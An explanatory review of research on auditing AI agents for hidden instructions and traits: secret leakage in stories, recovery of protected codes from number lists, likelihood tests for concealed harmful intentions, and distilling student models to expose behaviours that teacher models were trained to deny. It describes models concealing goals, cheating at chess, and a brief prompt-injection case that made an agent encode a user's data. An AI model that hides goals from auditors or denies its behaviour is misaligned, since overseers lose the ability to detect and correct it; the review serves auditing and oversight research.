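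The auditor needs to know which order the agent is following. For Opus 4.6, the guesser was right 78 per cent of the time under one order and 25 per cent under the other. If an auditor thought the two orders equally likely, the guess would be right about 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Holtzman and West also tried telling the guesser to look for conspicuous absences, which raised the score to 60 per cent for Opus and 70 per cent for Grok. For GPT-5.4, the score rose from 9 to 43 per cent, but this is closer to chance, so most of the information was lost. Reversing the answers the guesser gave without this instruction would have worked better.

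Across the seven models, the guesser named the secret word in 45 of 210 trials under the order not to reveal it, but in only 2 of 210 under the order to avoid associations with it. Even if the guesser knows what a story avoids, many words remain possible.

Sonnet 4.6 was an odd exception. Under the stronger order, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those whose secret words were "violin" and "copper". The one story whose secret word was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. Only three or four of the other 14 stories lacked a lighthouse, so an auditor who knew of this pattern could treat a story without one as roughly four times as probable when the secret word was "lighthouse" as when it was another word.

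Both effects may arise because a model has to process a forbidden concept in order to avoid it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B instructions such as "Do not mention white bear" and found that simple classifiers could still detect the forbidden concept in the model's activations. Texts that avoided the word were also slightly closer in meaning to the concept than texts written without a ban. For example, a ban on mentioning self-harm often led to passages about crisis management and safety planning. The average shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation, so an auditor could learn very little from one such text.

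### The effect of the task, the model and the reader

Stories leave a writer many free choices of setting, character and plot, and the secret can influence each one. More constrained tasks leaked less. In five-paragraph essays on a topic of the model's choice, only Llama 4 scored clearly above chance, at 71 per cent, apparently because it chose revealing topics, such as live music when the secret was "violin". The other four models scored between 45 and 53 per cent. On jokes with a setup of several paragraphs, Sonnet scored 72 per cent and DeepSeek 70 per cent, but on short jokes every model scored between 46 and 55 per cent.

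Short jokes did not reveal the secret words because the models kept telling the same ones. Opus 4.6 told a joke about scientists not trusting atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) also could not identify a hidden number from lists of integers from 1 to 10, because the lists hardly varied.

The jokes still leaked some information about the prompt. With no secret in its prompt, Opus told a different joke, set in a library, all 15 times. It told the library joke for only four of the secrets. The atoms joke would therefore have been strong evidence that the prompt contained a secret word, though not of which word. The guesser missed this because it had no record of what the model normally said. Secrecy may not have caused the difference, since only the prompts without a secret called the model "a creative writer".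 But an auditor who only wants to know whether a prompt has changed could use a difference like this.

Most deployed agents answer questions rather than write fiction, so their ordinary replies probably resemble the essays and short jokes more than the stories. An active auditor can ask for a story, but the agent may not write one.

Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message raised the score for all five models tested, to 94 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for GPT-5.4. Deployers normally put hidden instructions in the system prompt, so the lower scores from that placement are the relevant ones.

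Larger models leaked more. In the Llama 3 family, the versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the one with 70 billion scored 84 per cent. Google's Gemma 3 scored 59 per cent with 4 billion parameters and 83 to 84 per cent with 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep better track of the system prompt and write more varied texts. But if each model guessed from its own stories, as was the default, the small models may have been bad at guessing even if their stories leaked the word.

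Readers differ in skill. Opus 4.6 picked the right DeepSeek story 87 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek picked the right story 67 per cent of the time for Opus and 57 per cent for Sonnet. An auditor therefore doesn't need the agent's own model to read its stories, but she does need a good reader. With GPT-5.4's stories, Opus was right 43 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 50 per cent, so neither could tell which was right.

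### Decoy words

A deployer might try to hide the secret word by adding a second one. Holtzman and West told the writer to keep its secret and to avoid thinking about it by focusing on a decoy from another category, such as "copper" when the secret was "violin". With Llama 4, the score for the real secret fell to 51 per cent, while the guesser identified the decoy 71 per cent of the time. The real secret's score fell by 16 to 19 points for DeepSeek and Opus but stayed above chance, and Sonnet's leakage hardly changed.

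The guesser also tried to name the word in 75 trials. It got the real secret in 12 of them and the decoy in 9 others, so no trial revealed both words. Holtzman and West infer that a model writes towards one concept at a time. The counts only weakly support this, because if the two kinds of success were unrelated, only about 1.4 trials would be expected to include both, and about a quarter of the time no trial would.

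For an auditor, a decoy is worse than noise, because it can lead her to a confident accusation about the wrong subject.

### How strong the evidence is

Each score in the main comparison comes from about 420 trials but far fewer stories. Fifteen words form 105 pairs, and each pair appears four times, in both orders and with each word as the target. The paper's appendix refers to 15 stories for the instruction to avoid associations, one for each word. GPT-5.4's scores for single words also fit one story per word. Each word is the target in 28 trials, and the reported 4 per cent for "copper" and 86 per cent for "justice" correspond to 1 and 24 correct answers.

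The paper's significance tests treat the 420 trials as independent, but a story that happens to suit its word wins most of its 28 trials. If scores for single words have a standard deviation of about 30 points, an average over 15 words has a standard error of about 8 points, compared with 2.4 for 420 independent trials. Scores of 70 to 79 per cent are still clearly above chance, and scores of 9 to 30 per cent are still clearly below it. The scores of 42 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 45 per cent for Gemini under the order not to reveal the word could be due to chance. That is less likely for GPT-5.4, which also scored below chance on two other word lists, at 41 and 33 per cent.

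The choice of secret word also matters. Llama, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet scored only 60 to 70 per cent on 15 nouns, such as "judge", "ice" and "processing", drawn at random from a frequency list. Most words don't suggest a setting and related objects the way "lighthouse" and "violin" do.

An auditor's task is also much harder than taking a known secret word and choosing which of two stories it influenced. Guessing the word without a list of options is closer to what an auditor does, but the guesser still knew that a secret word existed and learned when a guess was wrong. Nobody would tell an auditor whether a guess was right. A deployer's instruction is also seldom a single word, and an instruction to steer customers away from regulators doesn't suggest obvious settings or images that might appear in a story.

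### Whole instructions as the secret

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) used complete instructions. One system prompt told the model Olmo 3 7B that it had "a secret desire to inflict harm upon the user", but that the situation offered no opportunity, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. Another replaced the desire to harm with a desire to become the user's closest friend. The model then gave short answers to 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about receiving too much change. Amram removed every answer that contained telltale words or that a judge model found harmful or odd. In a separate test that offered opportunities to do harm, the model gave harmful answers no more often with the harmful prompt than without it.

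Amram measured how probable the answers were instead of asking a model for its opinion of them. The Olmo base model, before fine-tuning, computed the probability of each answer twice, once after a paragraph describing an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user and once after a neutral description. Amram then summed the log-likelihood ratios over many answers. This is the ideal auditor's test for two candidate prompts, with written descriptions in place of the real prompts.

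Amram reports the results as AUC, the chance that a random set of answers from the secretly harmful model scores above a random set from the ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, a single answer gave 0.62, and 30 answers gave 0.94. When asked directly which prompt had produced the answers, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.48 over 30 answers, and the fine-tuned Olmo model scored 0.36. Given 30 answers and six candidate prompts, the base model chose the right prompt 56 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent by chance. The base model has 7 billion parameters, and Holtzman and West's guessers of about that size found nothing, so a failed guess does not show that a text carries no trace.

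Qwen's base model, from a different family, still reached 0.82 on Olmo's answers. An auditor may therefore not need a copy of the agent's own model, but she does need to name the intention she suspects. When Amram replaced the description with a general one, of an assistant with "a hidden intention", it separated the secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones just as well. But it also flagged answers from a model whose prompt only told it to love owls. The general description mostly detected the presence of a system prompt, which almost every deployed agent has.

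The dilemmas were also more closely related to the secret than they may appear, since a question about honesty can reveal something of a model's supposed character. When the task was continuing a number sequence, the base model could not tell secret harm from secret friendship (0.52). It could detect simple preferences from numbers, separating owl-lovers from train-lovers with an AUC of 0.96 over 30 sequences. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method that reconstructed prompts naming the favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs, but it needed the model's weights and 10,000 sequences.

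A ban on mentioning the subject removed part of the signal. The base model could distinguish ordinary text written by a model prompted to love owls from text by one prompted to love eagles with an AUC of 0.82. The AUC fell to 0.56, close to chance, when the prompts also forbade any mention of the animal. Under the same ban, the AUC for owls versus trains was still 0.80. An auditor might therefore identify the general category of a forbidden subject but not the specific subject.

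An auditor can't judge a single agent from a high AUC alone, because AUC measures only how well the scores rank sets of answers whose origin the experimenter knows. Amram found that the raw scores overstated the evidence, and that 10 nats typically amounted to about 3. Running the audited model under each suspected prompt and scoring those answers corrected most of the error, but a correction taken from a different model did not work. An outsider therefore needs access to the model behind the agent to make this correction. Even with access, the correction may fail for a goal set by training, since a model prompted to have the goal may not behave like one trained to have it.

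## Protected values that show because the model avoids them

Fairoze and colleagues trained a language model to recover protected numbers from another model's replies to harmless requests, and in some cases it succeeded every time. A human reader would have little hope of doing this, because a number such as 47 suggests hardly anything, whereas a secret word like "lighthouse" suggests settings and objects that can show in a story. Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leakage mainly to suppression, the replying model's systematic avoidance of the number it had to protect.

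### The predicate inference game

Fairoze and colleagues define leakage through a game between a challenger and an adversary, here the auditor. The challenger picks a model and a hidden text. The auditor sends *k* requests from an allowed set, reads the replies and guesses whether a predicate is true. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the hidden text, such as "the user's file mentions a pregnancy". The auditor's accuracy over many rounds measures the leakage. If the allowed set contains only harmless requests, the game measures leakage into ordinary output.

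The auditor's best strategy is to prepare before the game by running the same public model with hidden texts she has written herself, some that make the predicate true and some that make it false. She knows whether the predicate was true for each reply she collects, so she can estimate how probable each kind of reply is in either case. During the game, she uses these estimates to apply the likelihood-ratio test to the *k* replies. She doesn't need the model's weights, because she estimates the probabilities from sampled text. Hardware attackers prepare similarly, by practising on an identical device whose keys they set themselves.

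In the main experiment, the hidden text was a random code of one, two, four or eight digits, with an order not to reveal, hint at or encode it. For each of eight commercial models and each code length, the researchers drew 1,000 codes and collected ten replies per code to each of 18 requests, which ranged from lists of random numbers to recipes and invented sports results. They then trained a decoder, usually a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict each digit separately, using the replies, and tested it on the tenth of the codes they had set aside. When they asked for the code directly, all eight models refused in all 160 attempts.

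### Results for eight models

With one-digit codes, the decoder was right every time for six of the models, 99 per cent of the time for Grok 4.1 Fast and 37 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano. With two digits, where a random guess would be right one time in a hundred, it recovered every test code from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered the exact code 82 per cent of the time for Opus and 44 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, it never did better than chance on codes of four digits or more.

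These figures are best cases, because for each model and code length the researchers report whichever combination of request, number of queries and decoder worked best. All 63 different two-digit codes in the test set had also appeared in training, with other replies, so the decoder only had to recognise codes from its training data. An auditor can also train a decoder on every two-digit code by planting all 100 in advance. In a later test, the researchers kept ten codes out of training and added other numbers to the prompt. The decoder then recovered 38 per cent for Opus and 54 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 82 per cent for four-digit codes does not have this weakness, because the researchers kept those test codes out of training. Decoders trained on shuffled codes beat chance by at most two percentage points.

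### How an avoided number becomes visible

Suppose a model must keep the number 47 secret. When someone asks for random two-digit numbers, it draws evenly from 00 to 99 but never gives 47. An auditor asks for 20 numbers at a time. No single reply looks odd, because any given number is missing from about four in five lists of 20. But she can cross off each number that appears. After ten replies, or 200 numbers, about 13 numbers other than 47 will still be missing by chance. After 30 replies, there is about an 80 per cent chance that 47 will be the only number missing.

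To measure suppression, Fairoze and colleagues divide the rate at which the model gives the protected number by the rate expected if all numbers were equally likely, then subtract the result from 1. Suppression is 1 in the example and would be 0 if the model treated 47 like any other number. Opus scored 0.63 with two-digit codes, so it gave the protected number a little over a third as often as expected. Partial suppression like this is harder for an auditor to detect. In 1,000 numbers, she could expect the protected one about 4 times and each of the others about 10 times, but roughly three of the other 99 would also appear four times or fewer by chance.

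Models also avoid some numbers even when they have no secret to protect. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probability of every answer when 18 families of open models had to name a random integer between 1 and an upper limit of at most 100. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions gave multiples of ten at most 12 per cent as often as uniform random choice would, and almost never gave the lowest or highest number allowed. So the absence of 40 from a list is not by itself evidence that 40 is the secret. The auditor needs to know how often the same model gives 40 when it is protecting some other number, and a decoder can learn this from the codes she planted.

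With longer codes, a number's absence is much weaker evidence, because a list of 100 random four-digit numbers has only a 1 per cent chance of containing any particular one. The researchers therefore predicted the first digit, asked for 100 numbers beginning with it, predicted the second digit from those, and so on. Once the first three digits are fixed, only ten numbers are possible, so a missing one is easy to notice. Compared with the fixed requests, this method raised exact recovery from 44 to 82 per cent for Opus but lowered it from 44 to 23 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

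With eight-digit codes, the decoder identified the first digit correctly every time for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Avoidance of the exact code can't explain this, because a random list would almost never contain one particular eight-digit number anyway. Gemini must have changed something broader, such as how often its numbers began with that digit. For seven of the eight models, the decoder identified the first digit more than 30 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Grok 4.1 Fast is one of the seven, so it does leak some information about long codes.

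### Four tests of the explanation

If suppression causes the leakage, the decoder should recover the protected number but not other numbers in the same prompt. Fairoze and colleagues tested this by adding several numbers of the same length to the prompt. The decoder recovered those other two-digit numbers between 0.1 and 1.7 per cent of the time, close to the 1 per cent expected by chance. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had trained the decoder to recover the protected number. The models' own output is stronger evidence, because Opus produced the protected number 2 to 11 times less often than the others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never produced it.

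The effect can be fragile. In the same test, exact recovery fell from 38 to 3 per cent for Opus and from 49 to 1 per cent for GPT-5.4 when the code was one line in a file of personal notes, surrounded by a biography full of other numbers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it stayed between 54 and 62 per cent in every arrangement.

The second prediction was that models that suppress more would leak more. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three leakiest models, the correlation was 0.50, which is uninformative because any two rankings of three models have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Within this group, Opus suppressed slightly less than GPT-5.4 but leaked clearly more. Suppression may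 therefore help predict whether a model leaks, but there is no evidence that it predicts how much a leaky model will leak.

Suppression should also depend on how strongly the prompt's secrecy instruction is worded. The researchers trained a decoder on replies given under their standard instruction, then tested it without retraining on replies given under four other wordings. The table shows the percentage of individual digits in two-digit codes that the decoder got right, where chance is 10 per cent.

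| Model | Long formal policy | Code placed after the order | Standard order | One-line order | Confidential memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 71% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 47% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 49% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 14% | 23% | 24% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 11% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

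Opus and GPT-5.4 leaked the most under the most emphatic order and little or nothing under the casual one-line order, "Keep it private". A decoder trained on one wording may do worse on another simply because the replies differ. That could explain some of the low scores, but not the rise from 43 to 64 per cent under the long policy. Each score rests on only ten codes and one random split, so small differences in the table mean little.

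Bhardwaj and colleagues found that stricter orders had the opposite effect on the open model Qwen3-8B. They put a four-digit password in its system prompt, asked for ten random even numbers and tried to tell from one list which of four passwords the prompt contained, if any. They were right 79 per cent of the time under a plain order not to reveal the password, against 20 per cent by chance. Adding an order not to let the password affect the numbers lowered this to 60 per cent, and a warning of an audit for leakage lowered it to 44 per cent. The two findings may be compatible, because the long policy used by Fairoze and colleagues forbade the model to output the value, which encourages avoidance, while the stricter orders for Qwen3-8B mostly concerned the password's influence.

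Qwen3-8B also doesn't seem to have avoided its password. About 2 per cent of its lists contained the password exactly. A random list of ten even numbers below 10,000 would contain a given even number only 0.2 per cent of the time and would never contain an odd one, and three of the four passwords were odd. Even after removing every list with an exact or near copy of the password, Bhardwaj and colleagues identified 24 of 50 passwords exactly, using about 20 lists for each. They put each of the 10,000 possible passwords into the prompt and computed how probable the lists would then be. Suppression is therefore probably only one cause of this kind of leakage.

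A ban can even make a model say the forbidden thing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives the example that models asked to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris" often answer "Paris". *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) studied the same kind of effect in the probabilities of single words, not in complete replies.

In the last of the four tests, Fairoze and colleagues followed the open model OLMo 3 32B through its training. With two-digit codes, a decoder that learns nothing has 6.64 bits of uncertainty. The decoder's remaining uncertainty was 2.91 bits for the base model and 1.37 bits at the end of training. Supervised fine-tuning on examples reduced it most, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced it further. The trend is consistent with the idea that models leak more as they learn to follow instructions. However, the base model leaked more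 than half of the information before any of this training, so following a secrecy instruction is unlikely to be the whole cause.

### A trained decoder against a judge that reads the text

The usual test for leaks is to have a language model read a reply and judge whether it states or implies the secret. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used such a judge to test assistants that remember facts about their users. The study invented ten people with an average of 147 attributes each, on subjects such as health, money and legal disputes. Models wrote messages on each person's behalf, for example to a loan officer, and the judge checked which attributes appeared where they did not belong. GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1 per cent of a user's attributes after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40. With five attempts at every task, the figure was 25.1 per cent. Given enough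 replies, a judge can therefore find many leaks, but only those that a reader could detect from the text.

Fairoze and colleagues tested whether a trained decoder finds more. They gave Opus random selections from 15 memories about one invented user, had it carry out the *CIMemories* tasks, and trained a 3-billion-parameter decoder to decide whether a given memory had been in the prompt. They measured the decoder's advantage, which is the share of present memories it flagged minus the share of absent memories it flagged. The decoder scored 0.319, and a judge that only read the text scored 0.058.

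One email discussed changes in the user's productivity and mentioned four days' leave for a court case. Both detected the memory of that leave, but only the decoder detected a memory about having read two books on adoption, which the email didn't mention.

An advantage of 0.319 is far from reliable. The decoder flagged 64 per cent of the memories that were present but also 32 per cent of those that were absent, so if half of all memories were present, a third of its alarms would be false. When its threshold was set to match the judge's false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent, it found 14 per cent of the present memories, compared with the judge's 8 per cent. The result comes from a single user profile and concerns only whether a memory was in the prompt, not what it said. Suppression probably played little part, since the setup did not single out any memory for protection. The memories seem to have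 influenced the emails the way koalas or the colour yellow influenced other texts.

The paper also describes a prompt-injection experiment in which crafted messages made an agent encode a number from its user's file. No ordinary user would send such messages, so the result is not evidence about ordinary output.

### Why number lists leaked and recipes did not

Most of the leakage for two-digit codes came from requests for lists of two-digit numbers. Creative paragraphs, recipes, quizzes and invented sports results produced no detectable leakage from any model, although the requests called for many numbers. This seems to conflict with Holtzman and West's experiments, where open-ended stories leaked the most and short, predictable texts leaked nothing.

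The results agree once we compare the secret with the choices each task leaves open. A secret can show only if the model is choosing among things of the same kind as the secret and has real freedom in the choice. A word such as "lighthouse" can be a story's setting. A code such as 47 can't, but it could be any entry in a list of random two-digit numbers. Recipes contain numbers too, but the dish largely determines the oven temperature and the amount of flour. Holtzman and West similarly expect "violin" to leak in stories more than a closing bracket would.

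One of the experiments by Fairoze and colleagues does not fit this rule. They ran 178 real user requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, on six of the models with a one-digit code in the prompt. They then removed every digit from the replies. A decoder that used only numerical summaries of the replies' meaning identified the code 61 per cent of the time for Opus, against 10 per cent by chance. For GPT-5.4, a decoder that used only the length of the replies reached 41 per cent. Decoders trained on shuffled codes stayed near chance, which rules out luck but not an accidental difference in how the researchers collected replies for different codes.

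If the effect is real, a hidden number can influence text unrelated to numbers, and this can't be because the model avoids that number. But a one-digit code has only ten possible values, all of which appeared in training, and nobody has recovered a longer code from such replies.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor using this method has to know or guess which model the agent runs on, because decoders transfer only partly between models. With two-digit codes, a decoder trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered about 1.7 bits from Opus's replies, compared with 2.4 bits for a decoder trained on Opus. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports that a weaker stand-in model can be enough. Its method sent harmless requests to models that process both images and text and, with access only to their replies, inferred hidden context with up to 80 per cent success.

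The deployer can also change the model without notice. On 15 May 2026, xAI retired the two Grok models used in the main experiment and silently redirected their requests to other models, so Fairoze and colleagues could no longer test them. A decoder trained on the old models would have kept producing answers, but they would have been about a different model.

Training the decoder for a two-digit code takes about 4,000 requests, which cost about $3 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, $54 for Opus and $209 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The step-by-step method for four digits took 200,000 requests and would cost about $5,000 for Opus. These requests go to the public model, not the agent under audit, so only the model's provider sees them, and the auditor can use the decoder on every agent built on that model.

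The auditor must also know the format of the secret, because a decoder trained on two-digit codes can only output two digits. The prompt must also single out a particular item for protection. Fairoze and colleagues assume, without testing it directly, that a general instruction to be discreet gives the model nothing specific to avoid and so leaves no signal for the decoder. The nearest case in their data is the memory file, which ended with an instruction to treat everything in it as confidential. The decoder found nothing for Opus in that case but still got 66 per cent of digits right for Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps because the label "Account PIN" was enough to mark the number as secret.

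Hidden instructions are rarely numbers, but Fairoze and colleagues did not try to recover free-text secrets, because their method needs a finite list of possible answers. An auditor could write such a list, for example ten instructions that a support bot might have. She could then run a reference model under each instruction and train a decoder to tell the replies apart, though the true instruction may not be on the list.

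She would also have to choose requests that suit the suspected secret. WhatsApp's note gave the model something definite to avoid, namely data protection authorities and regulators. Asking for random numbers would probably reveal nothing about it, but a customer can naturally ask which organisations might help with a complaint. If a reference model without the note named a regulator in 80 per cent of its answers to that question, two answers without one would be as strong evidence as the 14 in the earlier example.

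## Training a second model on an agent's outputs to expose hidden traits

An auditor who has no list of suspected instructions for training a decoder can instead train a second language model to imitate the agent's replies, then study that model. In this process, called distillation, the agent is the teacher and the second model is the student. The student sometimes acquires traits of the teacher that no reader can find in the text, and the auditor can question the student freely because she owns it.

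### Preferences passed on through number lists

Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference by training on its outputs. They gave the teacher a system prompt saying that it loved owls and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trained on the remaining sequences without the owl prompt. It then named the owl as its favourite animal more often than it had before training. Teachers that had acquired the preference through fine-tuning also passed it on.

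Later studies repeated the experiment with open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 10,000 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent under the best of eight training settings.

Training on numbers might change a model's answers regardless of the teacher's preferences, so researchers also train control students on numbers from teachers without the trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used such controls to study a more worrying trait, cheating at chess against a program the teacher could not beat honestly. Students trained on the cheating teacher's number sequences cheated in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model and at most 7.3 per cent for the controls. These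 students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also showed the number lists to judge models and included them as examples in models' prompts. Neither method identified the trait. Shuffling the numbers in the replies destroyed the effect, which suggests that the order matters. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number with a random one drawn at the teacher's frequencies, and 40 to 92 per cent of the effect survived in a very small model, compared with only 5 to 36 per cent in a larger one. An auditor could count such frequencies herself, but she would not know which animal they indicated.

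### Why the student should start from the same model

Hu and colleagues point out that, on average, no system prompt makes a set of replies more probable than the prompt that generated them. The student trains without that prompt, so to match the replies, its weights have to change in a way that affects the numbers as the prompt would.

The original theory explains why this change also affects answers about animals, by looking at a single small training step. Let θ be the student's weights, L_distill its error in imitating the teacher's outputs, and L_trait its distance from having the trait. Each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces L_distill fastest. The effect on the trait is then approximately

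ΔL_trait ≈ −η ∇L_trait(θ) · ∇L_distill(θ)

where η is the step size and each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which that error grows fastest. If the two gradients point even slightly the same way, their product is positive, and learning the numbers also brings the student closer to the trait. The theory predicts this for a student that starts from nearly the same weights as the teacher did. With other starting weights, the same numbers can push the student in an unrelated direction.

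Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the formula on a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three meaningless outputs. The student was trained only to copy the teacher's meaningless outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the product was positive on 78 per cent of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the student still copied the meaningless outputs just as accurately.

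*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete account for language models. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. The vector makes the model favour cats and also changes which numbers it chooses, in ways peculiar to that model. Some prompts can't be replaced by a vector in this way. For four of 16 animals, including frogs and giraffes, adding the vector never produced the preference, and students didn't acquire it either.

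Students pick up much less of the teacher's preference when they start from a different model. Tang and colleagues compared each student's preference with the highest found in any control student. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97 per cent of students exceeded that level, with a median gain among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the student had different starting weights and had seen its original training data in a different order, 19 per cent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The preference can therefore transfer without a shared starting point, but the effect is then so small that an auditor has very little to detect.

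Ordinary prose can sometimes carry a trait even between different base models. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, passed an animal preference from a Qwen model to a Llama model through answers to chat requests and mathematics problems, after removing every answer that mentioned the animal or seemed related to it. The Llama model then named the animal 34 per cent of the time. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, cite follow-up work that traces this kind of transfer to faint hints in the wording, which judge models and people can often find by reading. An auditor who trains a student on a different base model from the agent's would probably learn little that she could not learn by reading the outputs very carefully.

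### Which traits come through

Ordinary answers can also carry traits unrelated to their wording. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated requests and removed any that touched on spelling or counting. Training a student model on these answers raised its counting score from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, scored 26.6 per cent. A student from another model family did not improve, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

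Students often pick up the subject of a teacher's preference without picking up whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 per cent of answers, compared with 42 per cent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 per cent for the original model. Students did pick up the teacher's attitude to the colour crimson, naming it as their favourite 65 per cent of the time if the teacher loved it and 3 per cent if the teacher hated it. An auditor who finds that a student is preoccupied with a company therefore shouldn't conclude that the agent promotes it.

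Behaviour that appears only under a specific condition is harder to pass on. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's token probabilities for 90,000 number sequences answered in French to 23.5 per cent of requests with women's names and to none with men's names. A student trained only on the text needed 4.5 million sequences, from a differently built teacher, and reached 17 per cent at best.

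### Questioning the student instead of the agent

Prasanna and colleagues turned the effect into an auditing method for models that may behave well whenever they recognise a test. They hoped that a student model would learn a hidden behaviour more easily than the habit of concealing it. The teachers were 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to deny it when asked. The student was the original Llama 3.3 70B.

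All the outputs were answers to ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public collection of tasks such as editing a sentence or writing a tweet. After training the student on these answers, the researchers asked it 50 auditing questions, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?", four times each. A judge model, given a description of the hidden behaviour, counted how often the student's answers acknowledged it. The researchers also asked the teachers the same questions for comparison.

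They also tested whether an auditor that did not know the behaviour could name it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a few of the answers, without a list of candidates, and either described a hidden behaviour or concluded that there was none. The table gives averages over the 14 behaviours, and its last two columns show how often this blind auditor got at least the topic right from three answers.

| System prompt during questioning | Teacher confesses | Student confesses | Blind auditor right about teacher | Blind auditor right about student |
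|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic description of the assistant | 4% | 16% | 25% | 39% |
| Prompt encouraging honesty | 7% | 40% | 21% | 61% |
| Prompt forbidding the model to deny having a goal | 22% | 65% | 38% | 78% |

The student's confession rates are the highest among 35 versions saved during training. Each rate is based on 200 answers, so picking the highest might inflate the result by about seven points through chance, far less than the rise from 22 to 65 per cent. The selection matters more for the blind auditor's result, because the auditor received answers from the version that confessed most. A real auditor could not pick that version without knowing the behaviour, and would have to examine all 35. Some students confessed less as training went on, perhaps because they were also learning to conceal the behaviour.

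The advantage over direct questioning shrinks when the auditor can read more answers. Under the strictest prompt, an auditor reading 20 answers identified the topic 87 per cent of the time for students and 80 per cent for teachers. With 50 answers, the blind auditor described the exact behaviour for 62 per cent of the teachers' samples but only 49 per cent of the students'. For example, it could tell that a student cared about animal welfare but missed that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals.

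False alarms are a serious problem. Prasanna and colleagues also trained a student on a teacher with no hidden behaviour. When the blind auditor was given 50 of this student's answers under the strictest prompt, it still reported a hidden goal 82 per cent of the time, usually maximising user engagement. The prompt seems to cause this, since the untrained Llama model produced even more false alarms. An auditor would need a control student and should discount any goal that both students state, but this would make it hard to catch an agent whose real goal is to keep users engaged. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, however, the control student confessed at most 1.5 per cent of the time.

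Visible examples of a behaviour in the training answers do not seem to fully explain why students confessed to it. A judge model found flattery in more than 80 per cent of the flattering teacher's answers, but it found favouritism towards researchers at Anthropic in only about 0.01 per cent of another teacher's, or about three answers in the whole training set. Removing all the answers that showed the behaviour did not significantly change how often students confessed. Another teacher grew more excitable over a long conversation, which the training examples could not show because each had only one reply. Its student still described the habit in over 80 per cent of answers. Behaviours that were more visible in the training data tended to produce more confessions, but that could be because they also influence the rest of a teacher's output more strongly.

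The method worked poorly on a second set of teachers, trained by a different procedure to conceal the same behaviours. These teachers confessed 0.3 per cent of the time and their students 7 per cent. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the procedure damaged the teachers' knowledge of their own behaviour, leaving their students little to confess, but they couldn't rule out that it trained the teachers to conceal the behaviours more thoroughly.

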